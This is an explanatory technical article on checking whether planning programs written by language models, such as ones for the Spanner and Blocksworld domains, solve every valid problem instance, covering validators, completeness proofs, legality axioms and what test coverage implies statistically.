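# Verifying LLM-generated planning programs without running them: what can be guaranteed about unseen problem instances

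## Planning domains and the programs that language models write for them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A planning problem consists of some objects, a description of the starting situation, and a condition that must hold at the end. The traditional tool is a planner, a program that searches for a plan for one problem at a time. Since 2023, several research groups have instead asked large language models to write planning programs, usually in Python. A planning program, which planning researchers call a generalized plan, takes any problem from a whole family, such as all delivery problems or all block-stacking problems, and returns a plan without searching.

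The family of problems is normally infinite, so nobody can test a planning program on all of them. Relying on the program therefore requires a reason to trust it on untested problems, and finding that reason starts with defining precisely what a problem and a plan are.

### Domains, instances and states

The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A planning competition committee chaired by Drew McDermott wrote its manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues), in 1998. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file, shared by every instance in the family, defines the object types, the predicates (properties and relations of objects) and the action schemas (action rules with placeholders for objects). The problem file describes one instance, with a finite set of objects, an initial state and a goal.

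A state is the set of atoms that are true. An atom is a predicate applied to particular objects, such as at(bob, shed). Any atom missing from the set is false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption.

Filling the placeholders of a schema with objects produces an action. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are a set of atoms to delete and a set of atoms to add. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, define the rest for the part of PDDL in which every condition is a plain conjunction of atoms and negated atoms. An action a is applicable in a state s if s contains every atom that a requires to be true and none that a requires to be false. Applying it produces the successor state

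s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying a in s removes the deleted atoms from s, then puts in the added ones, and leaves everything else unchanged. If a is not applicable in s, there is no successor state. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves an instance if every action is applicable in the state where it is applied and the final state satisfies the goal.

### The Spanner domain

Spanner is a small benchmark from the 2011 International Planning Competition. A man starts in a shed some distance from a gate with loose nuts, and there are spanners along the way. He can walk between linked locations, pick up spanners and tighten nuts, but each spanner works only once. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a test of how well language models reason about actions, includes the domain file, which has three action schemas. In the table, m is a man, s a spanner, n a nut, and l and l′ are locations.

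| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk from l to l′ | at(m, l), link(l, l′) | at(m, l) | at(m, l′) |
| pick up s at l | at(m, l), at(s, l) | at(s, l) | carrying(m, s) |
| tighten n with s at l | at(m, l), at(n, l), carrying(m, s), useable(s), loose(n) | loose(n), useable(s) | tightened(n) |

The journey is one-way because the instances contain link(shed, location1) but no link(location1, shed), and no action changes a link. Nothing in the table imposes this restriction, and someone who reads only the domain file could easily miss it.

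Stein, Jain and colleagues give a small instance with a man called bob, two spanners, two nuts and four locations. The links run from the shed to location1, from there to location2, and from there to the gate. Spanner2 lies at location1 and spanner1 at location2, both useable. Both nuts are loose and at the gate, bob is in the shed, and the goal is tightened(nut1) and tightened(nut2). The initial state has twelve atoms. Seven actions solve the instance:

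| Step | Action | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk from shed to location1 | at(bob, shed) | at(bob, location1) |
| 2 | pick up spanner2 | at(spanner2, location1) | carrying(bob, spanner2) |
| 3 | walk from location1 to location2 | at(bob, location1) | at(bob, location2) |
| 4 | pick up spanner1 | at(spanner1, location2) | carrying(bob, spanner1) |
| 5 | walk from location2 to gate | at(bob, location2) | at(bob, gate) |
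| 6 | tighten nut1 with spanner1 | loose(nut1), useable(spanner1) | tightened(nut1) |
| 7 | tighten nut2 with spanner2 | loose(nut2), useable(spanner2) | tightened(nut2) |

Suppose bob walks past location1 without stopping. He reaches the gate with one spanner, tightens one nut, and is stuck, because the other spanner is behind him and no link leads back. He makes the mistake at step 2, but it shows up only at the end. Spanner is also hard for conventional planners that estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring deletions, according to the documentation of *pddl generators*, a collection of programs that produce benchmark instances. In those estimates nothing ever becomes false, so one spanner is enough for every nut and bob is still in the shed after he leaves it, which hides the dead end.

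For a person the general strategy is obvious, and it fits in a few lines:

```
at each location on the way from the shed to the gate:
    pick up every spanner that is there
    walk to the next location
at the gate, for each loose nut:
    tighten it with a spanner that still works
```

A planning program for Spanner is a runnable version of these lines. Its loops let it handle a corridor of four locations or four thousand.

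### Why a program, and not a model call for each problem

Language models can now solve planning problems fairly well without writing a program, though they did so badly a few years ago. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models one attempt at each of 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best of three conventional planners, each given half an hour per task, solved 234. In the Spanner domain, three of the models solved all 45 tasks, and the best planner solved 38. An inability of language models to plan is therefore no longer a sound reason to have them write planning programs instead.

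*Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Dan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach of having a language model write a planning program instead of solving each task itself, and gave three reasons for it. Running a finished program is much faster and cheaper than querying a model for every new task. A program can also handle tasks of any size, whereas a model has to fit the task and the plan into its context window. And people can read and check a program before they use it.

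Having a model write one program for a domain is much cheaper than calling it for every problem, because the cost of those calls grows with the number of problems and the length of each plan. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve Python planners towards shorter plans. This cost an average of $1.82 per domain with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the resulting programs needed about half a second per task. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, spent about $5.50 on programs for 17 domains with a DeepSeek model. They also compared the best of these programs with a conventional planner that accepts any valid plan, however long. On tasks that both solved, the program was faster 97% of the time, and its plans were on average 1.1 times as long as the planner's.

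Being able to inspect a program matters most for guarantees. Because the program's text is fixed, anything established about it holds for every later run, provided that nobody edits it and that the software and hardware running it work correctly. A model called to solve a problem directly leaves only its answer to inspect, and a correct answer to one problem is little evidence that the next will be correct.

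The approach is limited because some domains have no simple program. Silver and colleagues give the example of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, which still requires search. When they asked GPT-4 about Sokoban, it correctly answered that no simple program exists, though they suspect it was repeating its training data, since this fact is well known. When they tried Slitherlink, GPT-4 did not recognise that this puzzle also lacks a simple strategy.

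### How the programs come about

This line of work began with the pipeline of Silver and colleagues. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, the domain file and two example tasks. They then asked it, in turn, to summarise the domain in a few words, describe a simple strategy that solves all its problems "without using search", and implement that strategy as a Python function. In early trials without the phrase about search, the model often proposed a search procedure. The function receives the objects, the initial atoms and the goal atoms, and returns a list of actions.

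An automatic debugging loop follows. The researchers ran the function on a small set of training tasks, at most ten, with a limit of 30 seconds each. At the first failure they sent the task back to GPT-4 with one of four kinds of feedback:

- the error trace, if Python raised an exception
- a note about a possible infinite loop, if the time ran out
- a description of the formatting error, if the output was not a well-formed list of actions
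- the complaint of a plan validator, if the output was well-formed but wrong as a plan

The loop ends when the function solves all the training tasks or after four rounds of feedback. In the second case, the last version is used despite its faults.

Spanner exposed a weakness in this design. GPT-4 tended to propose collecting all the spanners first and then tightening all the nuts, on the assumption that the man could walk back and forth. The link atoms in the example tasks ruled this out, but GPT-4 often kept assuming two-way links even after debugging. More careful coding could not fix this strategy, and the debugging loop was mostly good at small local repairs.

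Stein, Hodel and colleagues therefore moved part of the debugging earlier, to the strategy. Their model writes the strategy as pseudocode, in numbered and nested steps close to the structure of the eventual program. Because pseudocode does not run, they test it by giving it to a language model with one small task. The model writes a plan by following the steps, and a validator checks the plan. If the plan is wrong, the model has to generate an explanation of which part of the pseudocode caused the error and why, a step called reflection, before it revises the pseudocode. In one example, from a domain with trucks and aeroplanes, the pseudocode moved a package straight from truck to plane. The plan failed because the package was still inside the truck, and the reflection correctly identified the missing unloading step.

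This indirect test can misjudge the pseudocode even though the validator's result is correct for the plan. The model can make mistakes in following a sound strategy, or silently repair a bad one while writing the plan. After at most five revisions, the pseudocode that led to the most correct plans goes on to the coding stage.

Unlike the older loop, that stage has the model reflect before each revision of the code as well, and the feedback includes tasks that the program got right. The pipeline also produces several programs from the same pseudocode by shuffling the order in which the prompt lists the objects and goal atoms of the example task. One configuration allows three fresh starts with up to six revisions each, and another allows five starts with up to three revisions each. The pipeline stops early if a program solves all six debugging tasks, and otherwise keeps the program that solves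 the most. These changes raised the share of test tasks solved for every model the researchers tried. A newer version of the pipeline, by Stein, Jain and colleagues, has the model write the program in Lean, a language that also supports machine-checked proofs.

### What a plan validator checks

Both Python pipelines use VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe its origin in the third International Planning Competition, where the organisers had several thousand plans to check. VAL takes a domain, an instance and a plan. For the kind of PDDL in this section, it essentially applies the successor rule in a loop. It tests whether each action is applicable and updates the state, then compares the final state with the goal. It also handles actions with durations and quantities that change continuously, which make checking much harder.

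In the example where bob skipped the first spanner, he uses spanner1 on nut1. If his plan then ends with "tighten nut2 with spanner1", VAL rejects it at that action because useable(spanner1) is no longer in the state. If the plan leaves that action out, every step is applicable, but VAL rejects the plan at the end because tightened(nut2) is missing. VAL also prints advice on repairing a flawed plan, for instance which atom would have to be true at which step. Silver and colleagues passed this advice to GPT-4 so that it could repair the program rather than the plan.

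VAL checks one plan for one instance. It needs no information about where the plan came from, so it works equally well for plans from people, search planners and language models. But accepting the seven steps above establishes nothing about a corridor with five locations, or even about the same corridor with the spanners swapped, so it cannot certify the program itself for unseen instances.

One way to check a planning program is to run it on a sample of instances and validate every plan, as both pipelines do. This takes little compute and finds many errors, but the result depends on the sample. A Spanner program that stops after fifty locations passes every test with a shorter corridor. *Pddl generators* and similar tools supply most of the samples, and *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) notes that planning programs tend to differ in which instances they handle well,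 so a good score on one subset may not carry over to another.

Analysing a program's text means reasoning, by hand or with a tool, about its loops and branches to try to show that they lead to a correct plan for every instance. Stein, Hodel and colleagues did this by hand for the programs that had passed all their tests. Such reasoning can cover infinitely many instances, which no sample can.

Users can also leave the program uncertified and run VAL on each plan before acting on it. This stops every plan that VAL rejects, however bad the program is. But the check can't start until the instance has arrived, and if VAL rejects the plan, the user still doesn't have one that works.

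## What "solves every instance" means

A planning program is complete if it returns a correct plan for every valid instance of its domain. Proving completeness requires exact definitions of a correct plan and a valid instance. A correct plan is fairly easy to define, and most of the difficulty is in defining a valid instance.

### Termination, executability and reaching the goal

*Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits correctness into three properties. On a given instance, the program must terminate, its plan must be executable, and the state after the last action must satisfy the goal. A program can fail any one of these while meeting the other two, as some faulty versions of the Spanner program illustrate on the instance with bob, two spanners and two nuts.

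Suppose the program's last loop runs "while there is a nut at the gate" instead of "while there is a loose nut at the gate". Tightening a nut doesn't move it, so the condition stays true. The program finds all seven correct actions and then loops forever without returning them, so termination is the only property that fails.

Now suppose the program picks up the first spanner it comes to and uses it on every nut. It terminates, but the second tightening is not applicable because the spanner no longer works. Applying the action's effects anyway would leave both nuts tightened, so executability is the only property that fails. The same program is correct for every instance with a single nut, so a test set of only such instances would not reveal the fault.

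A program that always returns the empty plan terminates, and the plan is executable in any state because it contains no action whose preconditions could fail. The program fails only on the goal, because both nuts are still loose at the end.

Fang and colleagues call a program goal-reaching if, whenever it terminates with an executable plan, the final state satisfies the goal. A program that loops forever on every instance is therefore goal-reaching, so this property guarantees little unless the program also terminates and produces executable plans. In their experiments, they generated 182 small programs for 47 planning problems described with numeric counters, using two to five sample initial states for each program. For a problem called Hall-A, the programs built from two, three or four samples always terminated with executable plans but missed the goal from some initial states. The program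 built from five samples had all three properties. For Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children, every program was goal-reaching in this conditional sense, but none passed the joint test for termination and executability.

### The completeness theorem

Let solve be a planning program that takes an initial state s, including its objects, and a goal g. Stein, Jain and colleagues define completeness by the following theorem:

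```
for all states s and goals g:
    if ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g),
    then solve(s, g) is executable from s
         and ends in a state that satisfies g
```

The user supplies the validity constraints, ValidInit and ValidGoal, together with the PDDL domain. ValidGoal depends on s as well as g because a goal has to fit its initial state. In Spanner, for instance, the goal has to include every nut in s.

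In the theorem, a separate function computes the final state by applying each action's effects without checking its preconditions. The theorem's conclusion must therefore also require executability. Otherwise, the program that uses one spanner for every nut would count as correct.

The theorem has no clause about termination because it treats `solve` as a mathematical function, which has a value for every input. These programs are written in Lean, which accepts an ordinary function definition only after establishing that the function terminates. A Python program would need a separate proof of termination.

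The program is also fixed before the instance is chosen, so one program has to work for all the instances. The weaker claim that every instance has some program that solves it would be almost trivial, since for any solvable instance there is a program that just prints a plan for it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee short plans, which a user might also want. The Spanner strategy from the previous section is complete, but it picks up every spanner on the way, so with two nuts and twenty spanners, eighteen of its pickups are unnecessary.

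It also doesn't guarantee that the program is fast. A program could list all sequences of actions, shortest first, and return the first one that solves the instance. This program would be complete for any set of solvable instances, but on a large instance it could run for longer than anyone could wait. Tests of coverage normally have a time limit, which was 45 seconds in the experiments of Stein, Hodel and colleagues, so they also check whether the program finishes in time, which the theorem doesn't cover.

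Finally, the theorem doesn't cover unsolvable instances. The function solve returns a list of actions and cannot report that no plan exists. For example, given two nuts and one spanner, the Spanner program that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for Stein, Jain and colleagues tightens one nut, skips the other because no working spanner is left, and returns this plan without any warning. The program is still complete, because the constraints require at least as many spanners as nuts, which makes this instance invalid. But a user who doesn't check the constraints could mistake the result for a solution.

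### Why "all expressible instances" is the wrong set

The simplest choice would be to call an instance valid if PDDL can express it. A problem file fits a domain file if its initial state and goal use the domain's predicates with objects of the right types, and PDDL has no way to restrict the instances further.

In Blocksworld, the standard block-stacking domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time, and the atom on(a, b) means that block a rests on block b. The domain file allows an initial state to contain on(b, b), which puts a block on itself, or both on(a, c) and on(c, a), which make a circular tower. It also allows a block to be on the table and on several other blocks at once. The hand can lift a block only if the state lists it as clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Every block in a circular tower has something on top, so the hand can never take the tower apart unless the initial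 state wrongly lists one of the blocks as clear, which PDDL also allows. If the hand can't take the tower apart and the goal puts one of its blocks somewhere else, the instance has no solution. So no program can solve every expressible instance of Blocksworld.

Spanner has the same problem. PDDL allows instances with no man, with a man in two places, or with all the spanners at the far end of a one-way link.

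In practice, the intended set is usually implicit in the code of an instance generator. According to *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, this has forced researchers to make claims about "the set of instances that can be generated by generator X". Stein, Hodel and colleagues make this kind of claim about their best programs. Their program for Ferry, a domain in which a boat carries cars between locations, works for any number of cars and locations, but only if no car starts on the ferry and the goal doesn't include the ferry's position. The generator never produces instances that break these conditions. Similarly, goals in the Logistics benchmarks give destinations only for packages, not vehicles.

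*Generating Instance Generators* distinguishes between two kinds of constraint. Legality constraints exclude situations that make no sense in the domain, such as a circular tower, and are fixed once per domain. Subset constraints select the legal instances that matter for a particular purpose, such as those whose goal is a single tower. A car that starts on the ferry is legal, so only a subset constraint can exclude it. Formally, both kinds are conditions on initial states and goals, and a completeness theorem applies to both in the same way. A user needs to know about both because a program can fail on a legal instance outside its subset, as one Satellite program did when an instrument was already switched on at the start.

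### Legality axioms

To write such constraints down, Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024), in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains*, use axioms, a feature that PDDL already has. An axiom is a rule that derives new atoms from those in a state. Their rules for Blocksworld include these three, rewritten here in words:

```
above(x, y)  if  on(x, y), or on(x, z) and above(z, y) for some z
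illegal      if  above(x, x) for some x
legal        if  not illegal
```

The first rule defines `above` as the transitive closure of `on`, so x is above y if following `on` for one or more steps leads from x to y. A planner computes it by applying the rule until it derives nothing new. Suppose the state contains `on(a, c)` and `on(c, a)`. One round of the rule gives `above(a, c)` and `above(c, a)`, and another gives `above(a, a)` and `above(c, c)`. The second rule then derives `illegal`, so the third cannot derive `legal`.

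The order of evaluation matters when a rule uses "not". A planner that evaluated the third rule too early could mark a state as legal before finding the cycle. PDDL therefore requires the axioms to be layered, so that a rule can negate a predicate only if an earlier layer has fully computed it.

Further axioms for Blocksworld forbid two blocks directly on the same block, a block directly on two others, and a hand that holds something at the start. Each block must also be either on the table or on another block, but not both.

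The first rule refers to itself, and it needs this recursion because no single formula in ordinary first-order logic can forbid cycles of every length. One formula can forbid a block resting on itself, another can forbid a cycle of two blocks, and so on for each length.

#### Constraining the goals

To let the same rules constrain goals, Grundke and colleagues give every instance of a domain the same goal and move the goal's details into the initial state. If an instance should end with a on b, its initial state contains an extra atom such as on_goal(a, b). The shared goal is that on(x, y) holds whenever on_goal(x, y) does. Axioms can then require the goal to describe a single tower with no cycles. They can also relate the goal to the initial state. In a delivery domain with a road network, for example, an axiom can require that every truck with a destination can reach it.

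#### Exactly the polynomial-time properties

The paper's main theoretical result is that legality axioms can express exactly those properties of initial states that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. So for a fixed domain, a computer can always test in polynomial time whether an instance is legal, and axioms can express any property of initial states that a polynomial-time algorithm can test.

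The second half requires an addition to PDDL, a predicate that puts all objects in some arbitrary order. An algorithm reads its input in sequence, so it can always start with the first object, but rules cannot choose between objects that look alike. Grundke and colleagues illustrate this with domains whose instances list which cells are neighbours but give no directions. To check that the cells form a rectangular grid, the axioms have to assign rows and columns starting from one corner, but the corners all look alike. With an order, the axioms can start from whichever corner comes first. The result must be the same for every possible order, so the order does not affect which instances are legal.

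The proof that legality is testable in polynomial time assumed that axioms can always be rewritten in stratified Datalog, a simpler rule language from database theory. Grundke and Röger (2025) later showed that they cannot, because axioms are strictly more expressive. Axioms have the same expressive power as least fixed point logic, which is first-order logic extended with the kind of recursion axioms use. The result still holds because, by a classical theorem, least fixed point logic can express exactly the properties that are decidable in polynomial time when the objects have an order.

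Axioms limited to polynomial time are expressive enough for many domains, and sometimes they can even require that an instance is solvable. In Transport, trucks of limited capacity deliver packages on a road network. An instance is solvable if, for every package not yet at its destination, some truck with nonzero capacity can reach both the package and its destination. Grundke and colleagues express this condition in three axioms.

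Sokoban is beyond the limit. Its competition generator produces only solvable puzzles, and deciding whether a puzzle is solvable is PSPACE-complete, so almost certainly no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (Grundke, Helmert and Röger, 2025) gives legality axioms for the other nine domains of the 2023 competition's learning track but omits Sokoban.

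### Validity constraints in Lean

Stein, Jain and colleagues write their constraints in Lean, the same language as their programs and proofs. Their constraints for Spanner include the following:

- every link connects two locations
- no location is reachable from itself by following links
- there are at least as many spanners as nuts
- every nut is loose at the start
- the goal requires every nut to be tight

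The second of these makes the corridor one-way. If link⁺ is the transitive closure of link, the condition is

∀ l: ¬ link⁺(l, l)

This works like the rule that no block can be above itself. It excludes loops of any length, including the two-way links that GPT-4 wrongly assumed in earlier experiments.

Lean's logic is more expressive than legality axioms. It can quantify over predicates and plans, so a user could even write "some plan solves this instance" as a constraint. But nothing limits how hard a Lean constraint is to check. With axioms, someone who receives a new instance can always test in polynomial time, at least in theory, whether the guarantee applies to it. The Spanner constraints above are also easy to check, but only because of how they are written.

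The researchers based the constraints on the generators' code, example problems, domain descriptions and PDDL files. They inferred what each generator's author had intended and restated it in another language, which is easy to get wrong. There is some evidence on how often such errors happen, but it comes from legality axioms, not from Lean.

### Testing the axioms on competition instances

Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026), in *Verifinsta*, built a tool of the same name that decides whether an instance belongs to a domain with legality axioms. The tool first checks that the instance has the right kind of goal. It then creates a new planning problem with the same initial state, no actions, and `legal` as its goal. Without actions, the only possible plan is the empty one, so the new problem is solvable exactly when `legal` follows from the initial state. Any complete planner that supports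 axioms can then give the answer. Most of the experiments used Fast Downward.

They ran the tool on 1,688 instances from the nine competition domains, with five minutes and four gigabytes of memory for each.

| Domain | Instances | Legal | Illegal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | 188 | 149 | 7 | 32 |
| Floortile | 187 | 169 | 1 | 17 |
| Rovers | 189 | 155 | 5 | 29 |
| Spanner | 179 | 142 | 0 | 37 |
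| Blocksworld, Ferry, Miconic, Satellite, Transport | 945 | 945 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 1,688 | 1,560 | 13 | 115 |

The numbers for Childsnack come from a second attempt. In the first, verifinsta rejected 127 of the 188 instances. Most failed because the axioms required the number of bread portions and the number of filling portions to each equal the number of sandwiches, whereas the competition's generator sets both equal to the number of children. The researchers changed the axioms to match the generator, which left seven illegal instances. Four of these have as many portions as sandwiches, so they satisfy the original axioms but not the new ones. The other three have more gluten-free portions than children with an allergy.

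Because of this mismatch, a valid proof that a program was complete under the original axioms would have guaranteed nothing about 127 of the competition's own instances. Reading the proof would not have revealed this.

The tool can detect that axioms and instances disagree, but not which of them reflects the intended domain, so people had to decide which to correct. In Childsnack, the researchers treated the generator as correct. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, the error was apparently in the instance, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. Four of the five illegal Rovers instances require an image or a soil or rock analysis that no rover is equipped to perform. All 13 illegal instances are very small and seem to be at least partly handmade. Preliminary runs had also exposed small mistakes in the axioms, such as variables that did not exist.

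The 115 undecided instances are among the largest in their domains. The smallest undecided Spanner instance had 76 spanners, 42 nuts and 38 locations. Fast Downward ran out of time on 56 of the 115 and out of memory on 59, even though the test takes only polynomial time in theory. One cause is that the planner first writes out the rules for specific combinations of objects, and a large instance has a great many of these. Extending the time limit to 30 minutes settled only eight more cases. So a user may be unable to confirm with this tool that a guarantee applies to large instances, where a planning program is most useful.

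The study mainly tests whether the axioms are too narrow, because it can reveal when they reject an instance that people consider valid. Axioms that are too permissive would accept all the same competition instances, so the study would not reveal that they also accept invalid ones. Generating instances from the axioms and inspecting them can expose this kind of error. Grundke, Helmert and Röger's generator translates the axioms into a logic program whose solutions are exactly the legal instances of a given size. It works only for small instances, and in Blocksworld it starts to run out of time at 27 blocks, but a specification error can often show up in an instance with two or three.

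### Contradictory constraints and unsolvable instances

Constraints can also go wrong in ways that affect the truth of the completeness theorem itself.

Suppose someone adds to the Spanner constraints that every location has a link to another location, forgetting that the corridor ends at the gate. An instance has finitely many locations, so following the links must eventually lead back to a location already visited, which the acyclicity constraint forbids. If the constraints also put the man at some location, no instance can satisfy them all.

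The theorem is then vacuously true of every program. It has the form "if the instance is valid, then the plan is correct", which is true whenever the "if" part is false. Even a program that always returns the empty plan is complete under these constraints. A proof assistant would correctly accept a short proof that derives a contradiction from the constraints, since anything follows from a contradiction.

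One safeguard is to show that at least one instance satisfies the constraints. Bob's corridor would expose the mistake, because its gate has no onward link. But a single instance is weak protection. If the constraints contradicted each other only when there are two or more nuts, an instance with one nut would pass, and the theorem would still be empty for nearly every instance the user cares about. A varied collection of known instances is much better, and the verifinsta study provides one for the legality axioms. Stein, Jain and colleagues describe no such check for their Lean constraints. Their pipeline runs each program on six small instances, which validates the plans but not the constraints. However, several of their proofs are long and took many attempts. This is some evidence against an outright contradiction, which the model could have used to finish quickly.

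Constraints that admit an unsolvable instance have the opposite effect. Without the requirement of at least as many spanners as nuts, an instance with two nuts and one spanner is valid. No plan solves it, so solve cannot return one, and the theorem is false for every program. As Stein, Jain and colleagues point out, the theorem then cannot be proved. One unsolvable instance is enough to cause this, even though the Spanner program still solves every instance it solved before.

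Someone whose proof attempts keep failing may not know whether the program is wrong, the proof is just difficult, or the theorem is false because the constraints allow unsolvable instances. Finding a valid but unsolvable instance would settle the question, but quick tests for solvability can miss it. *Generating Instance Generators* uses an estimate that ignores deletions, and notes that unsolvable instances can pass. For example, an instance with two nuts and one spanner would pass because the estimate never treats the spanner as used up.

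Admitting an unsolvable instance is the safest of these mistakes, because it can waste a lot of effort but cannot produce a false guarantee. Contradictory or overly narrow constraints are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the user believes it covers more instances than it does.

Stein, Jain and colleagues left out two domains, Minigrid and Visitall, because it was not straightforward to specify which instances are solvable and exclude the rest. In Visitall, an agent has to visit the cells of a grid. The version used in earlier experiments can have missing cells, which may cut off parts of the grid, but a reachability condition like the one for trucks would probably be enough to exclude unsolvable instances. Minigrid, a grid world with keys and locked doors, looks harder, since whether the agent can get to a key may depend on which doors it has already opened. The constraint "some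 plan solves this instance" would cover both domains and is easy to write in Lean, but it would be of little use in a proof because it contains no information about what the plan looks like. The study's results therefore come from domains in which the researchers could describe the solvable instances in advance, and domains where this is difficult may well be harder to prove things about in general.

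## What passing tests shows

Planning programs written by language models usually come with a coverage figure, the share of test instances for which the program returned a correct plan. Even 100% coverage doesn't prove completeness. How strongly it supports completeness depends on where the test instances came from and what else is known about the program.

### Coverage results

The first results varied widely by domain. Silver and colleagues ran their GPT-4 pipeline ten times in each of seven domains and tested every program on 30 instances, typically much larger than the training tasks. On average, the programs solved 100% of the test instances in a hiking domain, 90% in Delivery and Gripper, 80% in Ferry and 60% in Heavy, but only 10% in Spanner and 1% in Miconic, a domain about lifts. Nearly every program either solved all its training and test instances, or failed at least one training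 task and did badly on the tests. An average of 80% therefore mostly reflects eight out of ten programs solving every test instance, rather than all ten failing a fifth of them.

Stein, Hodel and colleagues tested in 17 domains. Each domain had six debugging tasks and a separate set of test instances, most of them larger. A Python program's output can depend on the order in which it receives the objects and atoms, so the researchers ran every test instance with four random orderings and counted it as solved only if all four plans were correct. They also ran the whole pipeline three times per domain.

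The best average was 82%, for a DeepSeek model with three fresh starts. With five starts, the same model averaged 79% but wrote programs that solved every test instance in more domains. At least one of its three runs did so in 14 of the 17 domains, all except Minigrid, Rovers and Beluga (aircraft cargo handling). The table shows some of the five-start results.

| Domain | Test instances | Objects in debugging tasks (average) | Objects in largest test instance | Average coverage | Best run |
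|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 275 | 8 | 116 | 100% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 191 | 4 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Spanner | 34 | 19 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 178 | 12 | 438 | 88% | 100% |
| Transport | 53 | 14 | 75 | 67% | 100% |
| Satellite | 25 | 8 | 110 | 63% | 100% |
| Rovers | 25 | 12 | 28 | 35% | 60% |

The pipeline is less reliable than its best runs suggest. In Satellite, one run produced a perfect program, while the other two averaged about 45%. For all four language models in the study, the most common failure was a plan containing an inapplicable action.

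### Reading the perfect programs

Stein, Hodel and colleagues then read every program with a perfect score from the version with five starts. These programs covered 14 domains for DeepSeek and 12 for GPT-4o. For each domain, they described the instances the generator can produce, traced the main parts of the program, and judged whether it handles all of them. They also looked for solvable instances outside the generator's range that would break the program. They concluded that each program solves every instance its domain's generator can produce, at any size.

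Most of the programs have one main loop over the goal atoms, and each pass adds the actions that achieve one atom. If the loop body handles every situation that can arise, a larger instance only requires more passes.

The Blocksworld program that DeepSeek wrote is short enough to show how such an argument works. It first puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. In the first phase, it repeatedly finds a clear block that isn't on the table and moves it there. While any tower has more than one block, its top block is clear and not on the table, so the program always finds one to move. Each move leaves one fewer, so the phase ends.

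In the second phase, the program picks up the next block of a goal tower and stacks it on the one below. The block it picks up is still on the table with nothing on it, because the program places blocks in the goal's order. Every action is therefore applicable, and every block ends up in its goal position.

This argument works for any number of blocks, but it relies on the validity constraints. In a circular tower there is no clear block, and the program leaves the first loop early.

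#### Faults outside the generator's range

The search for instances that break the programs found some in most domains. Two of the three GPT-4o programs for Delivery give wrong plans if the deliverer starts away from the home base. The Miconic programs use a floor's name, such as f1-b0, to determine its building, and fail if floors are named differently. The Satellite program can fail if an instrument is already on at the start. Tests from the same generators couldn't have revealed these failures, because those generators never produce such instances.

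A program's dependence on names is easy to miss because PDDL attaches no meaning to them. A Ferry program that Silver and colleagues present as a success treats every object whose name starts with "c" as a car, so it would ignore a car called "van1". It also doesn't check whether each car has a destination, and for a car without one it would add an action that sails the ferry to a place called "None".

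These readings are stronger evidence than the scores, but they are informal. The published entries are a few sentences long, and no software checked them. The entries describe GPT-4o's programs and report that DeepSeek's were similar, so there is no entry for Blocksworld or Goldminer, where only DeepSeek had a perfect score. A person reading a program can also overlook a case that the model missed when writing it.

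### What a perfect score implies statistically

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the instances that some random generator produces. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a perfect score is unlikely, so a perfect score is evidence that p is small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would have a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

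For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Tests passed, with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 275 | 1.1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The six debugging tasks alone would therefore establish very little. A program that fails on one instance in ten could still pass all 25 Satellite tests. A user who needs a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 has to see 29,956 passes in a row. Even a program with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 10% chance of failing at least once in its next thousand instances.

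Stein, Jain and colleagues had only test results for Transport, the only domain where they had a program but no proof. Their program solved all the easy and medium test instances of the 2023 planning competition, which has 30 of each per domain. Sixty independent passes would give an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

#### The assumptions

The calculation requires independent draws, which benchmark sets rarely contain. Stein, Hodel and colleagues combined older collections with newly generated tasks. A program tends to succeed or fail together on instances made with the same settings, so 25 of them can provide much less information than 25 independent draws. Large instances are often the scarcest, so the evidence is weakest for the problems a user may most want to know about.

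The program must also be chosen before the tests are run. The "best run" figures don't meet this condition, because each is the score of whichever of three runs did best on the test instances. A program that fails on 10% of instances has a 7% chance of passing all 25 tests. With three such programs, the chance that at least one passes them all is 20%. Testing the chosen program again on new instances would remove this bias.

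The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. If a generator never produces instances where a car starts on the ferry, a program that fails on exactly those instances has a failure rate of zero under that generator. For a user whose ferry is often loaded at the start, the rate could be close to 100%. More tests from the same generator would tighten the bound but would not make it a better estimate of this user's failure rate.

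Instance size causes a similar problem that no choice of generator can fully remove. No distribution can give equal weight to infinitely many sizes. Any distribution puts nearly all its weight below some size, so a program that fails on every larger instance can still have a tiny failure rate. The Spanner program that stops after fifty locations is an extreme example.

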